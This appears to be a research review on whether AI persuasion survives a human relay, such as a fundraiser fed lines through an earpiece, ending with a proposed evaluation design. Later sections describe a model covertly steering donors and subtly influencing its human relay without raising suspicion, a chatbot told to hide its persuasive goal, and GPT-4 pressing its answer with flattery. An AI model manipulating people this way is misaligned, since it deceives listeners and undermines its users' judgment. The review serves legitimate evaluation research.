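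A fundraiser has to work at human speed too, so he would probably lose some of the model's persuasiveness. The restricted AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world, so a debater might gain nothing by delivering its messages, but most fundraisers are less skilled. The professional canvassers fell 5.9 points short of the unrestricted AI, while the restricted AI fell 4.2 points short. These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that a canvasser who could deliver the restricted AI's messages intact would gain a point or two. The researchers did not slow Claude down in the donation experiment, so we don't know how much of its much larger lead there would remain at human speed.

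The coaching tool resembles another kind of relay, in which the model gives all its help before the conversation. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Their performance improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. But they were learning general lessons for conversations with strangers, and a briefing about a specific donor might help more.

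### Why saying less persuades less

Short messages hold fewer facts. The researchers used software to measure *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. For example, "The ward turned away forty children last winter" would count as a claim, but "those children deserve better" would not. Restricting the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

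This evidence is partly correlational. The researchers randomly assigned people to the restricted or unrestricted AI, so we can be confident that the restriction caused the loss. But the restriction made the messages shorter and slower as well as less full of claims, and the experiment did not vary the claims separately from length and speed. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long messages that arrive at once may give people less chance to think of objections. Waiting a minute and a half may also let people's attention wander.

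The comparison across the 13 groups is weaker still, because nobody assigned the human persuaders a number of claims to make. Debaters who make many claims may also be better prepared or better at answering objections. Causation could also run the other way, if people who are already changing their minds ask more questions and so draw out more facts. Finally, correlations between group averages tend to be much stronger than correlations across individual conversations.

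Even if the claims persuade people, it is unclear how. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possibilities. Every claim may add a little, so a fundraiser would lose some persuasiveness with each one he has no time to make. Or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that the listener cares about. A fundraiser who already knows that the donor's grandson was a patient could then go straight to that argument and lose very little. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, and a donor who trusts the fundraiser may not need that sign.

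*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) explains the AI's advantage differently. In the study, persuaders tried to steer quiz takers toward a right or a wrong answer. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68% of the time and paid human persuaders 60% of the time, and the gap was wider for wrong answers. An analysis of the wording suggested that Claude expressed more conviction. If conviction were the main reason, the fundraiser's delivery would matter a great deal, since he could weaken a confident line by mumbling it. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AIs used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did.

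### From typing to talking

People speak much faster than they type, so a fundraiser can deliver words faster than the restricted AI. Suppose he talks for half of a 14-minute conversation, the median length in the policy experiments, at 150 words a minute. He would say 1,050 words. That is about three times the roughly 350 words the restricted AI sent (an average of 6.4 messages of 55 words) and a little over half the roughly 1,900 the unrestricted AI sent (6.5 messages of 294 words).

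We can't conclude that the fundraiser would recover about half of the 4.2 lost points, because we don't know how many claims his 1,050 words would contain. The unrestricted AI made about one claim every 50 words, while the restricted AI made one every 30, presumably because it had to be concise. At those rates, the fundraiser would make about 20 to 35 claims. He might well make fewer, since real speech is full of repetition and small talk.

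The donor is also listening rather than reading, so she cannot go back to a figure she missed, and by the end of a long answer she may have forgotten the beginning. Readers can skim, and some of Hackenburg's participants probably skimmed messages of nearly 300 words. The count of 37 claims covers everything the AI sent, which may be more than people took in. Longer conversations don't always persuade more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI advisers argued for true or false answers, and the number of messages in a conversation was not significantly related to their success.

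The restricted AI was slow as well as brief, with a minute and a half between messages. A coached fundraiser would probably also speak in short turns, but would answer within a few seconds. Neither version of the AI did this, and because the researchers changed length and speed together, their results don't show how persuasive short, prompt replies would be.

The figure of 1,050 words also assumes that the model supplies everything the fundraiser says and that he can repeat it fluently. In Corti and Gillespie's study, the boy who spoke for a professor managed only about 17 words a turn. If the model gave only three-word hints, most of the words and claims would be the fundraiser's own. If the donor does most of the talking, as many fundraisers would prefer, the fundraiser may have only four minutes to speak, enough for 600 words.

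### Does it help to hide the AI?

When a fundraiser delivers the model's argument, the donor thinks it came from a person. Several experiments isolate the effect of this belief by giving people AI-written text and varying only what they are told about its author.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. The messages shifted opinions by nearly 10 points on average. Messages with the human label shifted opinions about one point more than those with the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. The true difference probably lies between a 3-point advantage for the human label and a 1-point disadvantage. Over 90% of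 the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why the difference was so small. The data come from 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed.

Labels made no difference in a live chat either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers described GPT-4o to some people as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by similar amounts in both groups. But the "expert" label was ambiguous. In comments afterwards, 45% of the people who had received it clearly referred to a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

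*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and got a different result. Its 554 participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Most of them debated a COVID conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group discussed something else. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 points among those who believed they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to feel less judged by a machine. Instead, participants found the supposed human more neutral and less threatening.

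The size of that gap is uncertain because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in the human-label group, but made no matching exclusion from the AI group. The excluded people may have been harder to persuade in general. If none of them had changed their minds, including them would have reduced the average change from 13 points to about 9, only slightly more than in the AI-label group. The people who believed the deception may still be the more relevant group for a face-to-face relay, since few listeners in the earpiece experiments suspected a hidden source.

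Ballot and colleagues offer two reasons why their result differs from Boissin's. People may care more about the source when the subject is their own health, and the public may have grown warier of chatbots. The second reason would apply to every subject, including hospital fundraising, and would make hiding an AI more useful each year. A chatbot's reputation does seem to matter, since in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had come to see a chatbot as politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive. A human speaker would shield the model from this kind of bad reputation.

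A human speaker would deprive an AI's argument of the advantage of seeming to come from an AI. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read an argument against their own view. They were more open to it when they believed an AI had written it, because they thought an AI was better informed, less biased and not trying to persuade them. The experiments measured openness, willingness to share the argument and hostility to the other side, and people can be open to an argument without accepting it.

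People's own accounts suggest that trust is mainly a precondition for persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who had become less confident in a conspiracy theory after talking with an AI mostly credited its facts, evidence and logic, and few mentioned its trustworthiness. Those who had not changed their minds complained about thin evidence, but also about a lack of trustworthiness and objectivity. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but if these accounts are right, a human speaker would help most with listeners who would have dismissed a machine.

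### Weak arguments and hidden purposes

Naming a human author may help a bad argument more than a good one. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Flawed comments scored about 3.4 when the label named a human author and about 2.5 when it named an AI. The label made no difference to sound comments. People who saw the human label also spent less time on the task, which suggests they checked the reasoning less carefully. We should be cautious about this finding because comments with no label scored as badly as those with an AI label, which is hard to explain if people simply distrust machines. The experiment also didn't measure whether the comments changed people's opinions.

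Nahar and colleagues also tested labels for mixed authorship. Flawed comments labeled "written by human with AI assistance" scored as well as those labeled purely human, while those labeled "AI with human assistance" scored nearly as badly as those labeled AI alone. Participants took the first label to mean that an AI had polished a human's ideas. A fundraiser who repeats a model's arguments word for word could therefore tell the donor that he "had some help from AI" and lose little credibility, even though she would wrongly believe the ideas were his.

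Telling people what an AI is trying to do seems to matter more than telling them it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive chatbot about a policy. The chatbot shifted views by 12.6 points without a label and by a practically identical 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The effect fell to 6.3 points in a third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its persuasive goal.

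The label in this experiment added almost no information, since 98% to 99% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. The result therefore shows that reminding people about an AI has little effect, but it does not measure the effect of hiding one from people who would never have guessed. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) likewise found that a basic AI disclosure did not significantly change how people saw an AI system.

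The third group's result is more relevant to covert coaching. Learning the chatbot's purpose and method halved its effect, so hiding a purpose can make a persuader much more effective. How much a relay gains from this depends on what the listener already knows. The donor knows that a hospital fundraiser wants her money, so his earpiece hides little about his purpose unless the model is steering her toward some other goal, such as a particular fund. A friend who praises the hospital over dinner using a model's lines hides the whole attempt to persuade her.

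### Words from a friend

Labels change what people believe about an unknown author, but many speakers know their listeners personally. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues analysed a field experiment from the 2018 US midterm elections. Users of an app called Outvote chose friends from their phone contacts to text about voting. The app randomly skipped about one in twenty of these friends, which created a comparison group without users having to leave anyone out.

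Receiving a text from a friend raised a person's chance of voting by an estimated 8.3 percentage points. This is a form of word-for-word relay, because about 98% of the texts were a default script or a minor variant of one. Over a third of them used a single template from the voting charity Vote.org. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports that text messages in a separate study of the same election raised turnout by only 0.25 points.

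The relationship between sender and recipient probably mattered, since even the bottom of the 95% interval for the friends' effect (1.2 to 15.3 points) is several times the effect of the other texts. But we shouldn't conclude from the ratio of the two figures that friends are 33 times as effective, because the interval is wide, the two studies covered different voters and messages, and Outvote's users chose which friends to contact.

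These texts contained hardly any facts beyond the election date and where to look up a polling place. If a friend can get people to vote with two sentences, a speaker the listener knows may not need 37 claims. But most people already think voting is a good idea and need only a reminder. Changing a friend's mind about a policy, or persuading her to give to one hospital instead of another, is harder and may take more argument.

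The friends' advantage also differs from relay uplift. The donor trusts an old friend whether or not a model supplies his words, so trust raises the amount he collects in both cases. Trust adds to the uplift only if it makes the model's words more effective than his own. Schein and colleagues did not compare the scripts with messages that the friends wrote, so their experiment shows the value of the messenger but not of the script.

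### Being in the room

There is only modest evidence that seeing and hearing a speaker makes an argument more persuasive, though fundraisers and lobbyists evidently think it worth meeting people in person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies. Wittenberg and colleagues found in 2021 that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. Santoro and colleagues found in 2025 that good, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

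Hackenburg's own results suggest the same thing. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI's lead over them was the same 6 points. However, rapport may be hard to build by typing to a stranger for 15 minutes. The persuaders also chose their own tactics, so they may have taken the more personal approach with listeners who were harder to persuade.

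None of these studies put two people in the same room. Leaving a conversation in person is more awkward than closing an online chat, and it is harder to refuse someone who is looking at you. This social pressure could increase a donation without making the argument more convincing. Presence can also work against a speaker, as it did for the professor who spoke the boy's words.

### Getting the conversation started

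A human speaker can also raise the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they gave some participants a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. A second group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly challenged their view. The rest were a control group.

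Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would have shifted the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

A lack of opportunity explains much of the difference, but not all of it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage discussion of basic income, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned it. If the entire effect fell on the other 60%, it would still average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. The chatbot's remarks were also brief, and some came weeks before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards.

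A separate test found that a hidden slant can shift opinions once people discuss a topic at length, which supports the idea that the main obstacle was getting them to discuss it. Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and secretly instructed it to present social media favourably. Participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and some of the effect remained three weeks later.

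A human speaker can raise a subject more easily than a chatbot can. Asking about the hospital is a fundraiser's job, and a colleague can bring up an election at lunch without seeming odd, but a chatbot that did so while helping someone plan a holiday would look suspicious. Even a chatbot with a 14-point persuasive effect cannot persuade a donor who never opens the conversation. Being able to start the conversation could therefore outweigh the few points that a human speaker loses by saying less.

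### What the results predict

These studies used different topics, scales and listeners, so we can't simply add their effects together. But they suggest what to expect from different relays.

A stranger who relays a model's factual arguments about a policy should persuade less than the model would in a text chat, because he delivers fewer claims. On most topics, hiding the AI's involvement would recover at most a point or so of the difference, and his voice and face would add little more. He should still persuade somewhat more than he would without the model, unless he is already an expert or the coaching makes him awkward.

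But a human speaker could make the model slightly more persuasive on subjects where people distrust AI. Ballot and colleagues found a 6-point gap between the human and AI labels, which is larger than the 4.2 points the AI lost when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down. This prediction assumes that both effects hold in speech, and it depends heavily on one experiment with a questionable exclusion.

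A friend or long-standing adviser may well be more persuasive than any chatbot, especially when asking for something simple. But they would have much of that influence without the model, so the model could add little even when the person relaying its words is very persuasive. It should add the most when the friend has the donor's trust but lacks a good argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could not test any of these predictions, because they kept the human persuaders and the AI separate. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from passing on AI-written text. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers.

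## What happens when the relay edits, ignores or comes to believe the AI?

A model's suggestions reach a listener only if the speaker uses them. In several workplaces and experiments, people could send a model's text to someone else, edit it or ignore it, and researchers recorded how the recipients responded. All of these messages were typed, so the results are only a rough guide to what a fundraiser would do in conversation. Other researchers studied the people using the AI, whose own views and vocabulary may change before they speak to a listener.

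### How much of the AI's text gets through

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that customer service agents followed 38% of an AI assistant's suggestions on average. The study covered 5,172 agents who answered typed questions about business software. Some of them had an assistant built on GPT-3, which read each conversation and suggested replies that only the agent could see. A suggestion counted as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar, so the figure probably excludes replies that kept the idea but changed the wording.

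Agents followed more suggestions as time went on. The third who followed the fewest in their first month followed less than 20% of them, but by the fifth month their rate had risen by more than half. The most skilled agents' rate rose as quickly as the others', even though access to the system slightly lowered the quality of their conversations.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents used a suggestion in about 22% of their chats, and they sent suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. Nearly 18% of the agents given the assistant never used it.

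People accepted the AI's suggestions much more often in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 1,574 Americans discussed gun laws online with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, one person had an assistant that intercepted messages and offered three politer or more understanding versions. People accepted a rewording two-thirds of the time, according to the paper, although its text analysis covers only half as many replaced messages as that rate implies. The assistant interrupted people and made them choose, whereas Alibaba's agents could overlook a box on the screen. The rewordings also kept the sender's own point, so people gave up little by accepting one.

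Editing can be rare even when researchers ask for it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. For each proposal, an AI then wrote a paragraph from the person's rating, notes or full text. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed it 23% of the time, and usually only slightly. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

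A relay may reject many suggestions without filtering out the bad ones. Ni and colleagues compared the problem the assistant identified with the one the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The highest-rated agents used the assistant in 19.7% of chats where the two problems matched and in 15.5% where they did not. For the lowest-rated agents, the figures were 40.4% and 37.0%. If agents were catching most of the assistant's mistakes, these gaps would be much larger.

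A fundraiser in a live conversation has even less time to check a suggestion. Using it also takes more effort, because he has to listen to it and then say it, whereas an Alibaba agent could send one with a single click. He would probably ignore more suggestions than people do in typed chats, and catch fewer errors in the ones he used.

### How customers reacted

Customers seem to like conversations with AI-assisted agents somewhat more. At the software company, the tone of customers' messages improved by half a standard deviation after agents got the system. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats, but customers' answers to a satisfaction survey did not change. Managers decided when each agent got the system, so the comparison is not fully random, although a pilot with about 50 agents found similar effects on productivity.

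At Alibaba, giving agents access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. That average includes the many chats in which agents ignored it. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat, rather than never, would raise ratings by 0.18 points. A relay experiment could have a similar gap between the effect of giving a fundraiser a coach and the effect of the coach's lines that he uses.

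The assistant did not make customers less likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the agents still had to follow the same refund and exchange rules, so the assistant could improve the conversation but not what the agent could offer. Coaching may likewise make a fundraiser more pleasant to talk to without increasing the gift.

Customers of the assisted agents also sent shorter messages and fewer pictures, and more often replied with a brief confirmation. If a donor did the same, it would be hard to tell whether she was agreeing more readily or the fundraiser had left her less to say.

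Both studies found that the assistance helped weaker agents most and harmed the best ones. At Alibaba, access raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of agents by an estimated 0.81 points and lowered those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28. The best agents spent more time away from each customer while answering others, which may explain their lower ratings. A fundraiser talking to a single donor could not switch between people, but listening to an earpiece might also distract him.

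The size of these effects is doubtful. Agents who rank lowest over a few weeks have often been unlucky and tend to recover anyway, while some at the top tend to decline. The estimated gain for the lowest group nearly equals its entire rise during the experiment, from 2.18 to 2.98, so the estimate attributes almost none of that rise to such a recovery. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this problem in their own data and found no strong sign of it, so the general pattern is more credible than Alibaba's exact figures.

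We can learn more from customer service about how people use AI suggestions than about how much those suggestions persuade, because a customer with a missing parcel and the agent helping her mostly want the same thing. A salesman, canvasser or fundraiser often has to change what the other person wants.

### Messages about politics

In the gun-law experiment, people whose partner had received at least one suggested rewording rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted pairs. They also became more willing to respect their opponents' views. But the assistant had no additional effect on participants' opinions of gun laws, and the benefits had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again nearly three months later.

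Argyle and colleagues designed the assistant to change a message's tone without changing its argument, so they did not expect it to persuade anyone. Their result suggests that courtesy by itself changes few minds. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, found something similar without a human relay. They used a language model to vary the tone, justification and willingness to compromise of political messages. Changing these together produced better replies and more openness to other views, but did not change attitudes.

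Röttger and colleagues came closer to measuring relay uplift. They showed 7,996 new readers a selection of paragraphs that people had written alone or with AI, and measured the readers' opinions before and after. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than those written alone. In a separate experiment, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's author, and entrusted about 1.6 pence more to AI-assisted authors.

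The advantage depended on how much the AI changed readers' impressions of the writer. On average, writers seemed more confident and more extreme with the AI's help than in their own words. The AI's paragraphs moved readers 2.9 points further than the human ones where it changed impressions most, but were no more persuasive where it changed them least. One explanation is that a more forceful message persuades better. But the AI also changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so it may have had more room to improve those paragraphs. If so, poor speakers would gain more from a coach than good speakers would, just as the weaker customer service agents did.

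People did not want to seem more extreme, but they were reluctant to give up the AI text that made them seem that way. Warning them about this effect did not make them edit more. In another experiment, the researchers had the AI write several versions and used software to pick the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the added extremity by about half, but the share of people who preferred the AI's text to their own fell from 59% to 49%. The more faithful versions also made writers seem less clear and confident, which may explain the drop. A fundraiser choosing between lines might similarly pick the one that sounds best over the one that says what he thinks.

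### Choosing among the AI's drafts

People who spread propaganda can read an AI's articles before publishing them and discard the weak ones. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes the propaganda more persuasive. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021, they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians.

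| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Any of the GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from better instructions | 46.4% |
| The most persuasive GPT-3 article on each topic, written from better instructions | 52.7% |

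Among the articles written from better instructions, choosing the most persuasive one on each topic seems to add about six points. Goldstein and colleagues chose these articles using the survey answers rather than by reading them, so some probably came first partly by luck. A propagandist could test drafts on a sample of readers and publish the winner, but should expect a smaller gain. A fundraiser can't test several lines on the same donor and then use only the best one, because the donor has already heard them all.

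The 2.1-point gain from discarding two articles is a better guide to what a careful reader can achieve, because someone only had to notice that those articles did not make the intended claim. Better instructions helped by a similar amount, which suggests that people can improve an AI's persuasion as much by instructing it well as by checking what it writes.

AI can also help propagandists in a simpler way, by increasing their output. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed disinformation website, reports that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. Extra material is of little use to someone in a live conversation, who can say only a limited amount.

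### Influence on the person using the AI

The experiments by Jakesch and by Williams-Ceci mentioned earlier found that writing with a biased assistant can change the writer's opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, most of them with an assistant that suggested sentences. In the survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant had favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. An assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

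These writers wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only about 12% whole from the assistant. Those who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, but only 30% of this group noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, and more than half called them balanced and reasonable.

A suggestion may influence someone who rejects it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions with an assistant of this kind. A topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The team also interviewed 19 people while replaying their sessions. These writers often read suggestions before working out their own ideas, then developed what the assistant had offered. They still felt in full control because they could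 edit anything.

The link between suggestions and essays is hard to interpret, because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone who had started to write about loneliness might have got a suggestion about loneliness, but might have continued with the subject without it. The interviews make it more plausible that the suggestions influenced the essays, but they do not show by how much.

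Questioning an AI does not always protect people from its influence. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 employees of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. They used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment, and many questioned its recommendations. GPT-4 often responded with more statistics supporting its first answer. If they pressed further, it also apologized and flattered them, then added a wider range of arguments, but kept the same conclusion.

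Walsh's article does not report how many consultants changed their minds, so it is better evidence of the pressure they faced than of its effect. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Still, a fundraiser could easily run into the same problem. He might ask the AI whether the ward really turned away forty children and get a longer, more confident answer instead of a correction. He would then repeat the figure to the donor with more conviction, although nobody had checked it. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat.

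### How people persuade themselves

*Self-persuasion* is a change in someone's own view that comes from arguing for a position. Irving Janis and Bert King tested it in *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change* (1954). Students gave a short talk from an outline arguing for an assigned conclusion, while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further toward the conclusion than the listeners did.

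Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith used something like a human relay in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). After students had spent an hour on a dull task, the researchers paid some of them to tell the next person that it had been enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was reason enough to say something untrue, whereas the students who got $1 made sense of what they had said by coming to believe it. If they were right, a volunteer who repeats a model's claims might be more likely than a well-paid fundraiser to come to believe them.

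A later test supports the basic effect but casts doubt on that explanation. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a related experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view, and the researchers emphasised to only some of those writers that they could refuse. Feeling free to refuse should have led them to change their minds more, because they could not blame the researchers for what they wrote, but it made no significant difference. People who argued against their own view still ended up closer to the position they had defended than people who wrote about something neutral.

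How a speaker uses the material seems to affect how much it persuades him. In a 1956 follow-up, King and Janis found that students who improvised a talk after reading a script changed their opinions more than students who read it aloud. A fundraiser who builds his own argument from the hint "mention the beds" may therefore persuade himself more than one who repeats full sentences from an earpiece. Giving hints might therefore increase the model's influence over the speaker's beliefs, even though it reduces the model's control over his words. Nobody appears to have compared hints with full sentences using a language model.

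Self-persuasion could also explain some of the effect of biased writing assistants. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that biased suggestions changed people's attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. People who help write an argument may come to regard it as their own. But they may also pay more attention to a suggestion they have to accept or reject than to a finished argument, so the comparison does not prove that self-persuasion was responsible.

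### Adopting words without adopting beliefs

People can pick up an AI's wording without changing their beliefs. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* describes a picture game in which a chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the 496 players then described pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures with no chatbot present and used the two words 58% and 23% of the time.

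These players had learned a habit of speech, but saying "mug" didn't change what they believed about the object. Habits like this can also fade. In spontaneous conversations on science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level in the second year after ChatGPT's release. It later fell below that level, around the time people began to recognise the word as typical of AI text.

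Political wording is harder to separate from belief, but the social media experiment measured both. The biased assistants shifted the opinions in people's posts by about half a standard deviation, but shifted those people's later survey answers by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Some writers evidently argued for a view they did not fully adopt. Judging their beliefs by their posts would have overestimated how far the AI had changed their minds.

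People can also learn skills from an AI. When a technical fault disabled the software company's assistant, agents who had used it for several months still finished their chats faster than they had before they got it. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had often ignored them. People can also pick up an AI's errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who sorted images with help from a biased system in a simulated medical task went on making the system's errors when they later worked alone.

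A hospital fundraiser who takes suggestions from a model through an earpiece could change in several ways after a few months. He might pick up phrases it often uses, know better when to ask for money, or believe that one of the hospital's funds deserves more than the others. Only the last is a change in his opinion about where the money should go, but all three could affect what a donor hears from him when he works without the earpiece.

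### When the AI has an aim of its own

Suppose the fundraiser wants the largest possible gift and does not care which fund gets it. A model with the same goal only has to suggest lines he finds useful. But if its operator has instructed it to steer gifts to the research fund, the fundraiser must also be willing to recommend that fund. The model then has to influence him, or at least avoid making him suspicious, before it can influence the donor.

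In an invented example, each line the model offers moves donors 10 points toward the research fund if they hear it. If the fundraiser repeats one line in five, the average effect is 2 points per line the model offers. If he comes to prefer the research fund and repeats three in five, the average rises to 6 points, although the lines are no better. A test on donors alone could therefore give a misleading result for a model with its own aim.

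How strongly he resists would depend on how much the two aims conflict. He would presumably refuse to send the donor to a rival charity, but he might not object to the research fund if he has no strong opinion about it. The people who wrote about social media often failed to notice a slant even when it went against their own views. A subtle preference for one fund would be even harder to notice, because no single suggestion would seem wrong to him.

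Telling the relay about the instruction might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were harder to persuade when they thought a chatbot was biased. The warnings about biased writing assistants did not have this effect. This may be because the chatbot openly argued with people, which gave them something to resist, while the assistants offered to finish their sentences.

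As the relay comes to trust the AI, he could also question it less. The software company's agents followed more suggestions each month, and even the best agents did so when it was not improving their work. A fundraiser who has received good advice about donors for months may accept a line about the research fund that he would have questioned in the first week.

Counting the lines the fundraiser passes on would miss some of the model's influence on what the donor hears. He might reject a suggestion about the research fund but bring the fund up himself ten minutes later, as the writers studied by Bhat and colleagues may have done with their topics. Or he might become so convinced that he recommends the fund without a suggestion from the model. To detect this influence, researchers would have to measure the fundraiser's own opinion as well as the donor's.

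An experiment that requires the relay to read out every line avoids these complications, but the relay can no longer refuse. The result would apply fairly well to a model that shares the relay's aim, because the relay would have little reason to withhold its lines. For a model with a different aim, the experiment would measure how persuasive the lines are once spoken, but not how many the relay would have been willing to say.

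## How should an evaluation that includes a human relay be designed?

An evaluation needs one test in which the relay must repeat every line, another in which he may refuse, and some comparison groups that direct-dialogue evaluations lack. The design proposed below combines existing methods, mainly Corti and Gillespie's hidden earpiece and the randomised experiments on AI persuasion. Nobody appears to have run it as a whole.

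### Seven groups of listeners

Each listener would rate a policy or a charity, talk about it for about fifteen minutes, and rate it again. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, each opinion score is the average of three ratings from 0 to 100, so misreading one question affects the score less. Listeners would also receive a small bonus and could donate part of it, because people who change their opinion do not always act on it.

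Researchers would assign each listener at random to one of seven groups, or *arms*. The averages in the last column are invented examples.

| Arm | Whom or what the listener talks to | Average change in opinion (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| AI by text | The model, in a typed chat | 12 |
| AI by voice | The same model, speaking aloud | 10 |
| Word-for-word relay | A person who repeats everything the model sends to his earpiece | 8 |
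| Free relay | A person who may use, reword or ignore what the model sends | 9 |
| Unaided relay | A person with a silent earpiece | 6 |
| Expert-fed relay | A person who repeats everything a skilled human persuader sends to his earpiece | 7 |
| Neutral conversation | A person who discusses an unrelated subject | 1 |

The text chat lets the results be compared with tests developers already run. The spoken version shows how much the results change when the model talks instead of typing, without a human speaker. The neutral conversation controls for the slight changes people often make when they rate the same thing twice.

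The unaided relay wears an earpiece so that listeners in every relay arm see the same equipment. He should also get the same written briefing as the coached relays. Otherwise a coached fundraiser might do better only because he knew facts that a briefing could have given him, such as how many beds the ward had.

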